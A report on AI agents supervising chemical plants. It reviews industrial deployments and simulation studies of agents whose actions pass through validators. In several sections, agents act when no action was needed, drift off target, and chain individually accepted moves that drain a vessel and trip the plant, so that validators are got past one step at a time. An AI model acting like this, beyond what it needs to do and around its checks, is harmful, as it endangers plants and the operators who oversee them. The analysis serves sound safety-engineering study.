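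Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a larger process. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated agents control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas with a solvent called amine. The agents again moved from simulator training to live control, taking over sections of the unit in three phases (Yokogawa, 2025). Yokogawa reported initial reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use. It also reported a "significant decrease" in manual intervention by operators but gave no number. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

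Fadhili matters more than Yokkaichi for the alarm flood problem because it has several agents on connected equipment, so one agent's correction can disturb the equipment another agent controls. Yokogawa says in the announcement that the agents are coordinated, but doesn't explain how, or what happens if one of them stops.

More plants may soon try this kind of control. Yokogawa (2026) announced that a new version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, would go on sale on 19 November with AI functions as standard and support for AI control. A plant that buys the software doesn't also get the simulator or the months of review that came before direct control at Yokkaichi.

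### What the public record can show about failures

Sakura says the Yokkaichi system has run for more than four years without "model-related problems". That is encouraging, but the phrase could exclude many incidents, such as a bad sensor misleading the AI or an operator stopping it as a precaution.

Even a perfect record on one column would have limits as evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*, reports that Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said customers demand 99.9999% accuracy while frontier models "could be at 85%". At one decision every 15 minutes, 85% would mean about 14 wrong decisions a day, and 99.9999% would mean one in 28 years. Four years at that pace is about 140,000 decisions. If every one of them had been right, and each counts as an independent test, the record would establish an accuracy of about 99.998%,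 which still allows 20 times as many errors as Venkatarayalu's customers would accept. (A wrong valve setting is often harmless, because the next adjustment can correct it.)

Outsiders would probably never hear about most failures. If an agent chose a bad setpoint and the protective system tripped the unit, the event might appear only in the plant's own records. The CSB investigates serious accidents only in the United States, so it has no jurisdiction over the plants at Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Ruwais. A lack of published incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI control rarely goes wrong. It would be more useful to know how often operators stopped an agent, how often the fixed limits blocked its output, and how many trips followed one of its actions, but the companies' announcements include none of these figures.

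### Giving each operator more of the plant

Suppliers promise to change the operator's job as well as make it easier. In the June 2026 launch, Honeywell presented "increasing the operator's scope of responsibilities" as a benefit of Experion Cognition, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering. It also suggested that less experienced operators could run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's.

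Companies have a staffing problem. ENEOS Materials gives the retirement of experienced staff as one of its reasons for using AI. Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, argues that people in refineries can no longer keep up with the exceptions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). But giving more equipment to oversee to operators who already can't keep up makes sense only if the agent handles the exceptions reliably, including the rare ones for which it has the least evidence.

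An agent saves operators time mainly on ordinary days, but a plant needs its operators most during an upset. Suppose each section of a plant takes 40% of an operator's time in normal running and an agent halves that. A manager could then give one operator two sections, and the operator's average workload would still be 40%. Then a steam failure hits both sections, the agent stops, and each section produces 10 alarms in 10 minutes. At 49 seconds per alarm, one operator would need 163% of the available time to handle them all, whereas two operators would each have been busy 82% of the time.

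This is an inference from older alarm research. The published accounts of these deployments don't measure what happens when an AI agent lets a plant give each operator a wider area. At Toledo, even two operators could not keep up at a console meant for one, which shows how quickly a wide area can become too much to handle.

A good agent might still leave operators better off overall. If it prevented nine out of ten upsets, an operator responsible for a wider area could be overloaded for fewer hours a year, even if each remaining upset were worse. But the remaining upsets would tend to be the ones the agent couldn't handle, and the operator would face them with more equipment to watch and perhaps less practice. This would be particularly hard for an inexperienced operator, because the agent that contained the veteran's knowledge would have just stopped working.

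ENEOS Materials used its AI more conservatively. It describes the benefit as a lighter workload for its operators, and hopes to lighten it further by holding the column's level within 2% of its target. Removing a task that came up every 15 minutes frees a useful amount of attention, since an acceptable alarm load in normal running is about one alarm every 10 minutes. A company that instead wants to give each operator a larger area could first test whether one person can manage it by running a severe upset on a training simulator with the agent switched off.

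## How an agent proposes, checks and carries out a control action

Honeywell and Borouge gave few details of how the agent at Ruwais chose its actions or what would have blocked a bad one. Researchers have documented their own agents much more fully, although these run on simulated plants. In most designs, a language model proposes an action, a validator accepts or rejects it, and only an accepted action reaches the plant. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

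### One pump failure, step by step

Vyas and Mercangöz built OperAItor around this sequence. In its simulated plant, the heated vessel feeds a distillation column. Vapour leaves the top of the column, condenses and collects in a drum, and a pump returns part of the liquid to the column as reflux. If the reflux pump stops and nobody acts, the trays inside the column lose their liquid, and the protective system stops the plant about seven minutes later. The remedy is to start the working spare beside the pump.

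| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 34 measurements and 8 controller outputs | A confirmed abnormality and the readings that contribute most to it | Slow faults show up late |
| Diagnosis | Those readings, alarms, trends and pump states | A ranked list of faults, with "reflux pump stopped" at the top | Two faults look alike, or the real one is not in the catalogue |
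| Retrieval | The three likeliest faults, active alarms and failed pumps | Related equipment, limits and actions, including the spare pump | The plant records are wrong or out of date |
| Planning | The diagnosis and the retrieved facts | A brief with a goal, possible actions and constraints | The brief omits a side effect elsewhere in the plant |
| Command | The brief, current readings and permitted commands | "Start the spare reflux pump", with a justification | A permitted command makes things worse, or the model does nothing |
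| Validation | The command and whatever the validator needs to judge it | Acceptance, or a reason for rejection | A harmful command passes, or a useful one doesn't |
| Execution | The accepted command | A running spare pump | The pump doesn't start, or an active trip overrides the command |

Detection relies on how the plant's readings normally move together. Vyas and Mercangöz applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to 3,040 samples of simulated normal running. It reduces the 42 standardised readings *z* to 23 scores, *t* = *zP*, which keep 95.6% of the variation. For each new sample the software computes

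*T*² = Σ *tᵢ*² / *λᵢ*

*Q* = ‖*z* − *tPᵀ*‖²

where *P* is a fixed matrix from the training samples and *λᵢ* is the normal variance of score *i*. *T*² is large when the readings move together in the usual way but unusually far. *Q* is what remains after the software rebuilds the readings from the scores, so it is large when they stop moving together. With the reflux pump stopped, for example, the temperature controller calls for more reflux, yet the top of the column keeps getting hotter.

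A fault counts as confirmed when either number exceeds its threshold for three samples in a row, with two samples taken each minute. In separate tests, confirmation took two minutes for a stopped reflux pump and eight and a half minutes for a hydrogen vent that gradually lost capacity.

A stopped pump is easy to diagnose because the agent also receives each pump's running status. In the main test's 20 scenarios, a set of fixed rules ranked a true fault first in 14, GPT-5 nano in 15 and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three methods ranked a true fault in their top three every time. Most mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a pressure sensor that reads low.

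OperAItor stores the plant's equipment, measurements, alarms, trips and actions as 680 items joined by 1,157 links. For retrieval, it starts at the failed pump, follows the links one step in each direction and collects any action attached to the items it reaches.

This only works if the links are right. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that helps engineers at two gas power plants trace what can cause a shutdown. It can't change anything in the plant. The first prototype used an image-reading language model to extract the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF. Results from single pages looked plausible, but over the whole document only 51% of the extracted connections were correct. An agent relying on those connections could start the wrong pump and cite plant documents to justify it. Control engineers then pointed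 out that their engineering software could export the same structure directly, and the new version loaded that export in under 10 seconds.

Fu and Gabriel also replaced searches planned by a language model with fixed queries, which returned the same items every time, used a twentieth of the tokens and cut the median delay to a third. One block name appears in more than 150 places in the control logic, so the assistant asks the user which one they mean. A supervisory agent with nobody to ask would have to stop or guess.

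Before validation, OperAItor's software rejects any command that names unknown equipment or a setpoint outside its range, but the remaining commands can still be mistaken. In a scenario where the reflux drum was leaking, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint, which was permitted but drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no agent. Adding the relevant level and control-loop information to the models' instructions did not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. In a follow-up on six failed scenarios, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini had that information but sometimes kept proposing more reflux while the drum was draining.

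### Kinds of validator

A validator has to stop harmful commands without also blocking the useful ones. OperAItor can check commands with fixed rules, a simulation, a second language model, or rules and simulation together. (A plant can also require a person to approve each action, which costs attention instead of computing time.)

#### Fixed rules

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for judging a proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. The agent must submit a structured record with each command. Software checks that the record is complete, that its evidence exists in the plant's data, and that it names the relevant hazard. The software then checks the agent's authority, the plant's operating mode and the required procedure steps. Failing any check disqualifies the action.

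The agent might justify starting the spare reflux pump by citing the signal that shows the main pump has stopped. It can't cite its own diagnosis, because the rules treat that as a hypothesis. Misra and colleagues also count holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions, so an agent that is unsure of the fault can pass by asking someone to check a sensor. An agent can fail despite a correct diagnosis if it exceeds its authority. That authority may shrink during an upset, but the agent can't expand it by claiming to need more.

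The rules don't need a model of the plant's physics, but engineers have to write them for each plant, and a mistake in the rules affects every verdict. Their main weakness is that they don't predict a command's effects. For example, a command to lower the level setpoint of a leaking drum could satisfy every rule about evidence, authority and procedure.

Vyas and Mercangöz separately tested the rules on proposals designed to be inadmissible, one for each of the 20 scenarios. The rules blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a protective function. Vyas and Mercangöz give the reasons for those rejections but do not explain why the rules did not block the other eight.

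#### Simulation

A simulation validator copies the plant's current state into a model, applies the proposed commands and runs the model forward. OperAItor runs it forward 30 minutes. The validator also runs the model without the commands. A proposal passes outright only if the disturbed readings return to normal and stay there for at least two minutes, with no trip and no new high-priority alarm. If no proposal passes, the validator can still send the best one, as long as it gives a better result than doing nothing. This fallback matters because the standard for passing outright is strict. When GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, its first proposal met the standard in only 3% of decisions.

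The version that adds simulation to the fixed rules asks a narrower question, which is whether the command brings the plant too close to a trip. For a reading *s* with normal value *s*₀ and an upper limit *L*, it defines the margin

*m* = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* − *s*₀)

so that *m* is 1 in normal running and 0 at the limit. It rejects a command if the forecast crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 lower than with no action. The heated vessel normally runs at about 63 °C and trips at 75 °C. Suppose it would peak at 69 °C with no action, a margin of 0.5, and no other reading is closer to its limit. A command that raised the peak to 71 °C would leave a margin of 0.33 and pass. One that raised it to 72 °C would leave 0.25 and fail.

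A simulation can catch the mistake with the leaking drum, but only if its model is accurate. OperAItor used an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true state and all active faults. A model of a real plant would have to start from measurements. If it relied on a pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar low, its forecast would start 1.2 bar too low, and a change that would cause a trip might pass the check. *From Detection to Action* adds that a simulation can only test actions against faults that engineers have already modelled. Even an exact forecast of one action can miss the harm done by several in succession, as Alhazmi found with a six-hour forecast.

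#### A second language model

OperAItor's language-model judge is a second call to the model that proposed the command. It receives the readings, the diagnosis, the brief and the proposal, and uses written criteria to assess whether the command addresses the fault, moves the right variable in the right direction, is proportionate and avoids protective limits. This validator is the easiest to set up because it needs neither a plant model nor a formal set of rules. But it doesn't calculate what the command will do, and it is likely to repeat the error that led to a bad proposal.

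#### Retries

A rejection is most useful if it leads to a better proposal. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend feedback that states which limit the action would breach, by how much, and on what equipment. They would allow many retries with rule checks, which take almost no compute, but few with simulations.

Retries work well when the rules are explicit and complete. In Vyas and Mercangöz's 2025 experiments on 180 randomly generated diagrams of operating states, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid recovery route within five retries. OperAItor allows four proposals per decision. If none passes both the rules and the judge, the agent sends no new command and the control loops continue as before.

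### Plant stops in the OperAItor test

Vyas and Mercangöz tested four small language models on 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults. They tested all four in a version where the agent normally made one decision per fault, and another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. They also tested GPT-5 nano in a version where it could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault persisted. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, compared with 18 without an agent.

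| Model | No validator | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every agent did better than no agent. In the single-decision test, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral each had seven stops without a validator and between five and eight with one, so the validators contributed little to the result. Almost every combination of model and validator failed in the same seven scenarios, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking reflux drum. A model that handled all the other scenarios would therefore have seven stops with any validator.

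Validation mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly. Checking its actions with simulation or fixed rules reduced plant stops from nine to five, while using the judge increased them to 11. Repeated decisions give an agent more chances to do harm. In one scenario with a failing hydrogen vent, repeated production cuts and pressure changes upset the balance between the vessel and the column. The reflux drum ran low, and the plant stopped after the vent was working again. The two versions of the test also differed in diagnosis and feedback, so the number of decisions may not explain the whole difference.

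Llama 3.2 3B has the most striking result, with stops falling from 13 to seven under fixed rules. The drop was probably not mainly due to the rules catching bad commands, because in the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama without a validator did nothing. With the rules, it started the spare within two and a half minutes. Filling in the required record, or reading the feedback after a rejection, may have led it to a usable command. Vyas and Mercangöz also note that differences in planning could have contributed.

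Each combination ran only once per scenario, so small differences are weak evidence. If Llama did better with the rules in six scenarios and worse in none, a difference that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. GPT-5 nano's improvement from seven to five would occur by chance half the time. The reported savings of $209,000 to $265,000 for the three stronger models add little information, because the study assigns a fixed cost of $20,000 to every stop.

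In the four condenser faults, the condenser lost 80% of its cooling effectiveness, and no permitted command could restore it. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated using spare pumps, changing production, applying emergency cooling, opening an extra hydrogen vent and setting new column temperatures, one at a time. None of these actions kept the plant within its limits. A combination might have worked, but if only one action could be taken, the right choice was to escalate. Current leading models are much stronger than the four tested and would probably choose better commands, but they would face the same loss of cooling.

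The study did not report how many alarms an operator would have seen with and without the agent, so it shows the agent's effect on plant stops but not on operator workload.

### Fault recovery on two simpler plants

*From Detection to Action*, an earlier paper by the same research group, tested a similar sequence with ten runs per fault. The agents worked on simulated mixing tanks and a simulated reactor that needs cooling. The monitoring software identified each fault for them, so the study tested recovery but not diagnosis.

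In 50 runs on the mixing tanks, covering five faults, GPT-4.1-mini recovered every time and the older GPT-4o-mini recovered 41 times. (The published totals of 60 and 51 appear to include ten runs without a fault.) Both models always handled a complete pump failure, but GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only five of ten runs when the pump was degraded. It always switched on the equipment it needed, but it often also switched on the degraded pump, even though the recovery plan had already routed the liquid around it.

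On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When the cooling valve stuck nearly shut, GPT-4.1-mini found safe setpoints in all ten runs, usually after about two rejections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four, each time on its first proposal. In the other runs, the validator correctly kept its unsuitable proposals from the plant, but the feedback never led it to a good one.

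### Where predictive control did better

Comparing an agent with no intervention is a weak test. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compared one with model predictive control on a simulated 40-stage distillation column. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose target purities for the top and bottom products, and a predictive controller adjusted the column to meet them. The same controller also ran alone with fixed targets. Each score below is the 95th percentile of the total deviation from the required purities over time, so lower is better.

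| Task | Predictive control alone | With the agent above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the required purities from an unusual starting point | 162 | 59 |
| Hold them after a change in the feed | 0.38 | 3.9 |

The agent helped when the column started far from its targets, where the controller's linear model is least accurate. This result may overstate the agent's benefit, because roughly half of its 800 runs on that task broke down before finishing. Rosenthal also did not test a predictive controller with a nonlinear model or one that adapts to operating conditions, either of which might have matched the agent's performance.

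Predictive control alone was about ten times better at holding the column steady. Rosenthal concludes that language-model supervisors should not be used for this kind of routine regulation, but part of the problem was that the agent's instructions told it to minimise the error without making clear that the required purities were fixed. In one test condition, the agent treated the disturbed state of the column as its new target in six runs out of ten and followed it further off specification. Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced that to none and cut the median error from 6.4 to 0.13. Rosenthal tried the new wording in only three conditions and did not repeat the full comparison, so the true gap could be much smaller than tenfold.

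The agent was not a good substitute for predictive control either. Under the original instructions and normal operating conditions, when the agent set targets directly for ordinary control loops, the loops performed worse in all four feed disturbances than they did with fixed targets.

Rosenthal also tested a simulation validator, which ran each proposal 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits. In the condition where the agent had drifted, the validator cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77 but did not bring the column back to specification. Each early step away from the target looked safe by itself, so the validator accepted it. When it finally blocked a proposal, it substituted the last accepted target, which had already drifted.

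The validator blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals in the main test. A design mistake caused 534 of these blocks. The required purity of the top product and the validator's upper limit were both 99%, so the controller's normal overshoot of less than 0.1 percentage points counted as a violation. In one condition, the validator rejected the required purity itself at the start of all 50 runs, and every run ended there. Still, 318 of the blocks replaced a worse target with the correct one. But a plant would need to leave room between its operating targets and the validator's limits.

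### Whether the answer arrives in time

Predictive control calculates its next move in under a second. Rosenthal's agent was meant to make 95% of its decisions within 60 seconds, which fits a five-minute cycle. In *From Detection to Action*, a single call to the model took two or three seconds, but the average run took between 33 and 52 seconds. Simulation, retrieval and repeated decisions took up much of the remaining time.

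Because OperAItor paused its plant during each decision, delays did not affect the agent's results. In the single-decision test, GPT-5 nano averaged 8 seconds per decision without a validator, 28 with a validator that used fixed rules and 118 with one that used simulation. Qwen3 and Mistral, which ran on a local graphics processor, averaged 336 and 405 seconds with simulation.

Those delays could matter if the reflux pump stops, because the plant stops about 410 seconds later. Waiting two minutes for statistical confirmation would leave the agent about 290 seconds. GPT-5 nano would finish in time with any of the validators, but Qwen3 and Mistral with simulation would typically finish after the plant had stopped. They might just meet the deadline if the pump's own alarm started the agent immediately, but a pump that starts in the last few seconds would probably not refill the trays in time.

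A simple automatic rule could start the spare pump as soon as the main one stopped, without a language model. Vyas and colleagues themselves advise against using an agent where a set of rules already covers the problem. An agent is easier to justify for unanticipated faults, but those are also the faults for which engineers are least likely to have an accurate simulation or a complete set of rules to check the agent's answer.

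## Unneeded interventions and harmful sequences of actions

Control loops correct many disturbances by themselves, so an agent that can respond to faults must also recognise when not to act. An action taken on a disturbance that the loops would have corrected is an unneeded intervention. Most of these do little harm, but several in a row can cause a trip that would not otherwise have happened. The most detailed evidence comes from Alhazmi, of the petrochemicals company SABIC, who ran agents on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and counted both unneeded interventions and trips.

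### The plant and the agent's options

The Tennessee Eastman process makes two liquid products from four gases. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, with 41 measurements and 12 things to adjust, mostly valves (*Self-Optimizing Control of a Large-Scale Plant*, by Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues, gives a full description). The compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor, so a disturbance downstream eventually reaches the reactor too. The reaction gives off heat, and the plant is unstable without control. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if the reactor, separator or stripper becomes too full or too empty.

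Alhazmi left the ordinary control loops running but started each agent's run with two sets of advanced loops switched off. The composition loops correct the mix of reactants, and the override loops cut production when the pressure nears its limit. The agent could switch either set back on, or use the setpoints, prepared procedures and shutdown described earlier. It made a decision when a new alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. Each time, it received a summary of the last four hours, chose a diagnosis from a list of 12, and proposed one action or none.

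A validator checked each proposal against fixed limits on the size and timing of changes. For setpoint changes and loop switches, it also copied the plant's exact state and simulated the next six hours twice, with the action and without it. It rejected an action that would:

- cause a trip within six hours when doing nothing would not;
- bring a trip forward by more than six minutes; or
- leave the reactor within 25 kPa of its pressure limit or 3 °C of its temperature limit, and at least 1 kPa or 1 °C closer than doing nothing would.

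Vessel levels only had to avoid a trip. Alhazmi set no safety margin for them, because vessels absorb disturbances by filling and draining.

In five of the 13 scenarios, the ordinary loops kept the plant within its limits for all 48 hours, so the right decision was to do nothing. Another five ended in a pressure trip unless there was some intervention beyond the ordinary loops. The last three required a change in the product mix that the ordinary loops could not deliver. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three different sets of measurement noise, for 39 episodes in each of four model configurations, or 156 in all. The primary model was Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort.

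For comparison, Alhazmi ran the same episodes with the ordinary loops alone, with full conventional control (both sets of advanced loops on from the start), and with a script of nine alarm-response rules. The script had the same information, options and validator as the agents.

### Trips and lost production

| Configuration | Trips in 39 episodes | Acted when no action was needed (of 15) | Final diagnosis right (of 39) | Average production, m³ |
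| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loops only | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine-rule script | 0 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

The agents prevented nearly all the trips that happened with the ordinary loops alone. They had three trips in 156 episodes, while full conventional control had none in 39. That difference is weak evidence that the agents are less safe, because if both were equally likely to trip the plant, all three trips would fall among the agents' episodes about half the time.

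The difference in production is clearer, with the agents making 6–12% less product than full conventional control. In the scenarios that led to a pressure trip without help, the primary model fed the reactor about 19% less, but the average peak pressure was only 23 kPa lower. An operator might also cut production to be safe, but doing so regularly is expensive if the existing controls are sufficient. Engineers had tuned the conventional control for this plant, so an agent might compare better at a plant with poorer controls.

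The agents' good record on trips also depended on loops that engineers had already built. In a separate test without language models, Alhazmi applied a single fixed response to many different disturbances. Switching on the override loops kept the plant running in every group of disturbances, so an agent could avoid most trips without a correct diagnosis. The composition loops would be less useful in a plant that had switched them off because an analyser had failed, since they would have no reading to act on.

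### Acting when no action was needed

Across the four configurations, the agents acted in 40 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, even though their instructions were to leave self-correcting disturbances alone. They still intervened when every summary included an exact forecast of the next six hours if they took no new action.

Only one of these 40 episodes ended in a trip, and some of the actions were probably harmless, because any accepted action counts, including switching on an advanced loop. Full conventional control scores zero partly because its loops are already on. An agent that only switched on the same loops would have left the plant in the same configuration, but Alhazmi would have counted that as an unneeded intervention.

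However, the limit of 12 decisions per episode may have kept the count down. The primary model reached that limit in all 39 episodes, for a total of 468 decisions. It made a decision at least every two hours, so it would have used all 12 by about halfway through each run. An agent on continuous duty would have more chances to interfere.

Simple rules can also intervene too often. Alhazmi ran the script and the conventional controls on 64 further scenarios, again with three sets of noise. The script acted in 78 of the 135 episodes that needed no action (58%). It had the best record on trips, avoiding them in 191 of 192 episodes, slightly more than the 189 under full conventional control, but it violated operating limits about 11 times as often.

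Other kinds of agent have similar trouble holding back. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave software agents 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, in which the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best of 17 models handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. The ability to hold back was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, so a more capable model will not necessarily show more restraint. This is only an analogy for plant control, because the agents had to notice problems such as missing information or conflicting instructions, not predict whether a disturbance would fade.

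The primary model could also fail to act when it should have. In an early version of Alhazmi's test, the summary listed the target and measured values for the product mix but not the difference between them. In one scenario, the model did nothing in all three runs and left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary stated the difference, the model switched on the composition loops every time, and the error fell to 0.2 points. An agent's decisions can depend heavily on how engineers present the readings.

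### Diagnoses that did not last

The models were much better than the script at finding the cause of a disturbance. The primary model's first diagnosis was right in 10 of 39 episodes and its final diagnosis in 26, while the script's final diagnosis was right in only three. The primary model named a correct cause at some point in 33 episodes but kept to that diagnosis in only 22 of them.

One of the three trips resulted from GLM-5.2 abandoning a correct diagnosis. The scenario combined a change in the product mix with random variation in the feed. GLM-5.2 identified the feed problem and switched on the composition loops just after hour 6. About half an hour later, it wrongly concluded that the plant had lost a feed stream. The setpoint changes it made in response overfilled the stripper, and the plant tripped at hour 22.

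Another trip began with a wrong diagnosis. The reactant mix had changed just as the plant was raising production, but Sonnet-5 at low effort blamed a sticking valve. It switched on the override loops, changed vessel-level setpoints four times, and didn't switch on the composition loops until hour 4.6. The stripper overfilled and tripped the plant at hour 11.6. In the same scenario at high effort, the model diagnosed the problem correctly, switched on the composition loops an hour earlier and avoided the trip. One pair of runs can't show that more reasoning generally makes an agent safer, especially since the low-effort version acted unnecessarily in fewer episodes.

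### How five accepted moves drained a vessel

The remaining trip is the clearest example of an agent causing the problem it was meant to prevent. The feed composition was varying randomly, which the ordinary loops could handle on their own, and the reactor pressure was close to normal. GLM-5.2 nevertheless diagnosed several faults at once. In five actions between hours 4.0 and 9.6, it switched on the override loops, cut production by 25%, switched on the composition loops, and changed reactor and pressure setpoints.

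These five actions had all passed the validator, but together they caused large swings in the liquid levels downstream. The stripper drained until its low-level trip stopped the plant at hour 16.5, about 12.5 hours after the first action.

The timing explains part of the failure. A six-hour forecast made at the last action ended at hour 15.6, 54 minutes before the trip. The stripper level was probably very low by then, but the validator's only minimum was the trip level itself. Forecasts for the earlier actions ended sooner and assumed that the agent would take no further action.

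Six hours is short for this plant. In *Base Control for the Tennessee Eastman Problem*, McAvoy and Ye (1994) designed a control system for the same process and found that the recycled gas made some responses take 20 to 40 hours to die out. The agent could request its own forecasts of up to 12 hours, and one made at hour 9.6 would probably have predicted the trip.

A longer forecast would not fully solve the problem, because the validator compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. By the fifth action, the forecast for doing nothing already includes the effects of the first four. If those four have made a trip inevitable, the fifth can still pass as long as it doesn't make the trip happen sooner.

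For example, suppose the heated vessel's level loop is in manual, the level starts at a steady 60 kmol, and the low-level trip is at 20 kmol. An agent makes three moves, six hours apart, and each one increases the net outflow by 2 kmol an hour. The table applies Alhazmi's six-hour check to each move.

| Time | Level | Net outflow after the move | Forecast without the move | Forecast with the move | Result |
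| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 h | 60 kmol | 2 kmol/h | 60 kmol after 6 hours | 48 kmol after 6 hours | Accepted |
| 6 h | 48 kmol | 4 kmol/h | 36 kmol after 6 hours | 24 kmol after 6 hours | Accepted |
| 12 h | 24 kmol | 6 kmol/h | Trip in 60 minutes | Trip in 40 minutes | Rejected |

The validator correctly rejects the third move, but the vessel still trips an hour later. Someone would have to reverse the first two moves to prevent the trip, and a validator that only accepts or rejects proposals cannot do that.

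Rosenthal's 30-minute check let a slow drift through in the same way. In one round of tests, it also blocked seven of the agent's attempts to return to the required purities, but this did not happen in a later round.

Simulating one action at a time can still prevent some harmful sequences. In Vyas and Mercangöz's scenario with a failing hydrogen vent, an unchecked agent's repeated changes stopped the plant, but the plant kept running when a validator simulated each action 30 minutes ahead. That validator favored actions that would return the readings to normal, whereas Alhazmi's accepted any action that didn't bring the plant too close to a limit. This may explain the different results, although each version ran only once.

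In Alhazmi's test, the simulation check made no measurable difference to the primary model. It rejected none of that model's proposals, and all 39 episodes also ran to the end without the check.

### Safeguards and the cost of a gate

Alhazmi proposes a fixed rule that blocks the agent from acting whenever the forecast shows the plant staying within its safety limits and production targets without intervention. The agent can't ignore this rule, as it could an instruction to the model. With an accurate forecast, the rule would probably have stopped the first of the five moves that drained the stripper.

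A second rule would let the agent drop a diagnosis only when new measurements contradicted it statistically. Under this rule, GLM-5.2 could not have switched to an imaginary feed loss without evidence. But the agent might also keep a wrong diagnosis for longer, and the primary model's first diagnosis was usually wrong. The agent would therefore need some way to verify a diagnosis before the rule applied to it.

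Alhazmi also recommends checking whole sequences of actions and rejecting quick setpoint reversals, which can cause slow swings in vessel levels. One way to check a sequence would be to keep the forecast made before the agent's first move and compare every later move with it, so that damage from earlier moves isn't treated as normal.

A minimum level would be simpler. If forecasts for the heated vessel had to stay above 40 kmol, the validator would have rejected the second move, leaving 14 hours to correct the first. But a minimum would also block some useful actions that use a vessel to absorb a disturbance.

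After an action, software should keep comparing measured levels and pressures with the predicted ones. If they diverge, Alhazmi would transfer control to an operator or to automatic "safe parking", which moves the plant to a safe operating point without shutting it down. The agents' summaries already compared predictions with results one and two hours after an action, but that was probably too early to reveal a problem that took half a day to develop.

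Alhazmi tested the gate only in a small pilot, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four of the 13 scenarios. The pilot measured the share of the run that the system managed without handing control to an operator.

| Forecast used | Without the gate | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Includes the active disturbance | 1.00 | 0.408 |
| Assumes no disturbance | 0.845 | 0.395 |

In a 48-hour run, 0.408 means the agent is in charge for about 20 hours and an operator for the other 28. A gate that takes up this much of an operator's time would remove most of the reason for having an agent. The pilot results also don't include the number of unneeded interventions the gate prevented, so it is impossible to tell how much the plant benefited.

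The drawback may come more from the pilot's design than from the idea of a gate. If the forecast shows that the plant will be fine without action, the system could do nothing and keep watching. It needs an operator only if a refusal by the gate also triggers a handoff, or if the gate is so conservative that it blocks actions the plant needs.

Forecast errors could be a greater problem for a gate in a real plant than in Alhazmi's main test, which gave the simulation the plant's exact state and the active disturbance. This makes the agents' failures in the test more convincing, because poor forecasts can't explain them. But a forecast in a real plant would have neither piece of information, and if it was too optimistic, the gate would block the agent just when it needed to act. In one of the feed-composition scenarios, the plant under its ordinary loops tripped on pressure about four hours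 after the disturbance started, so even a delay of an hour or two would use up much of the available time.

All these results come from one simulated plant. The three runs of each scenario differed only in measurement noise, and each model produced only one sequence of decisions per run, so the rates could change considerably with other disturbances or repeated runs. Newer models may also make fewer unneeded interventions.

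The test also had no human operators, who sometimes intervene unnecessarily too, so it is hard to judge whether acting in 40 of 60 quiet episodes is worse than ordinary practice. A comparison should be feasible because Ung (2025) built PER4Mance, a training-style simulator based on the same process, to study how operators use AI diagnosis during alarm floods. Researchers could give operators and agents the same five scenarios that need no action and count how often each group intervenes.

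## Handing control back to the operator

When an agent runs out of options, or someone switches it off, the operator has to run the plant. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is harder than designers tend to assume. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which are mostly rare and difficult. Operators used to practice for these by doing the easier tasks that are now automated.

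An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots, corrects the overshoot, and can't easily tell whether the plant's odd behaviour comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. An operator who takes over suddenly also has to act with less knowledge of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

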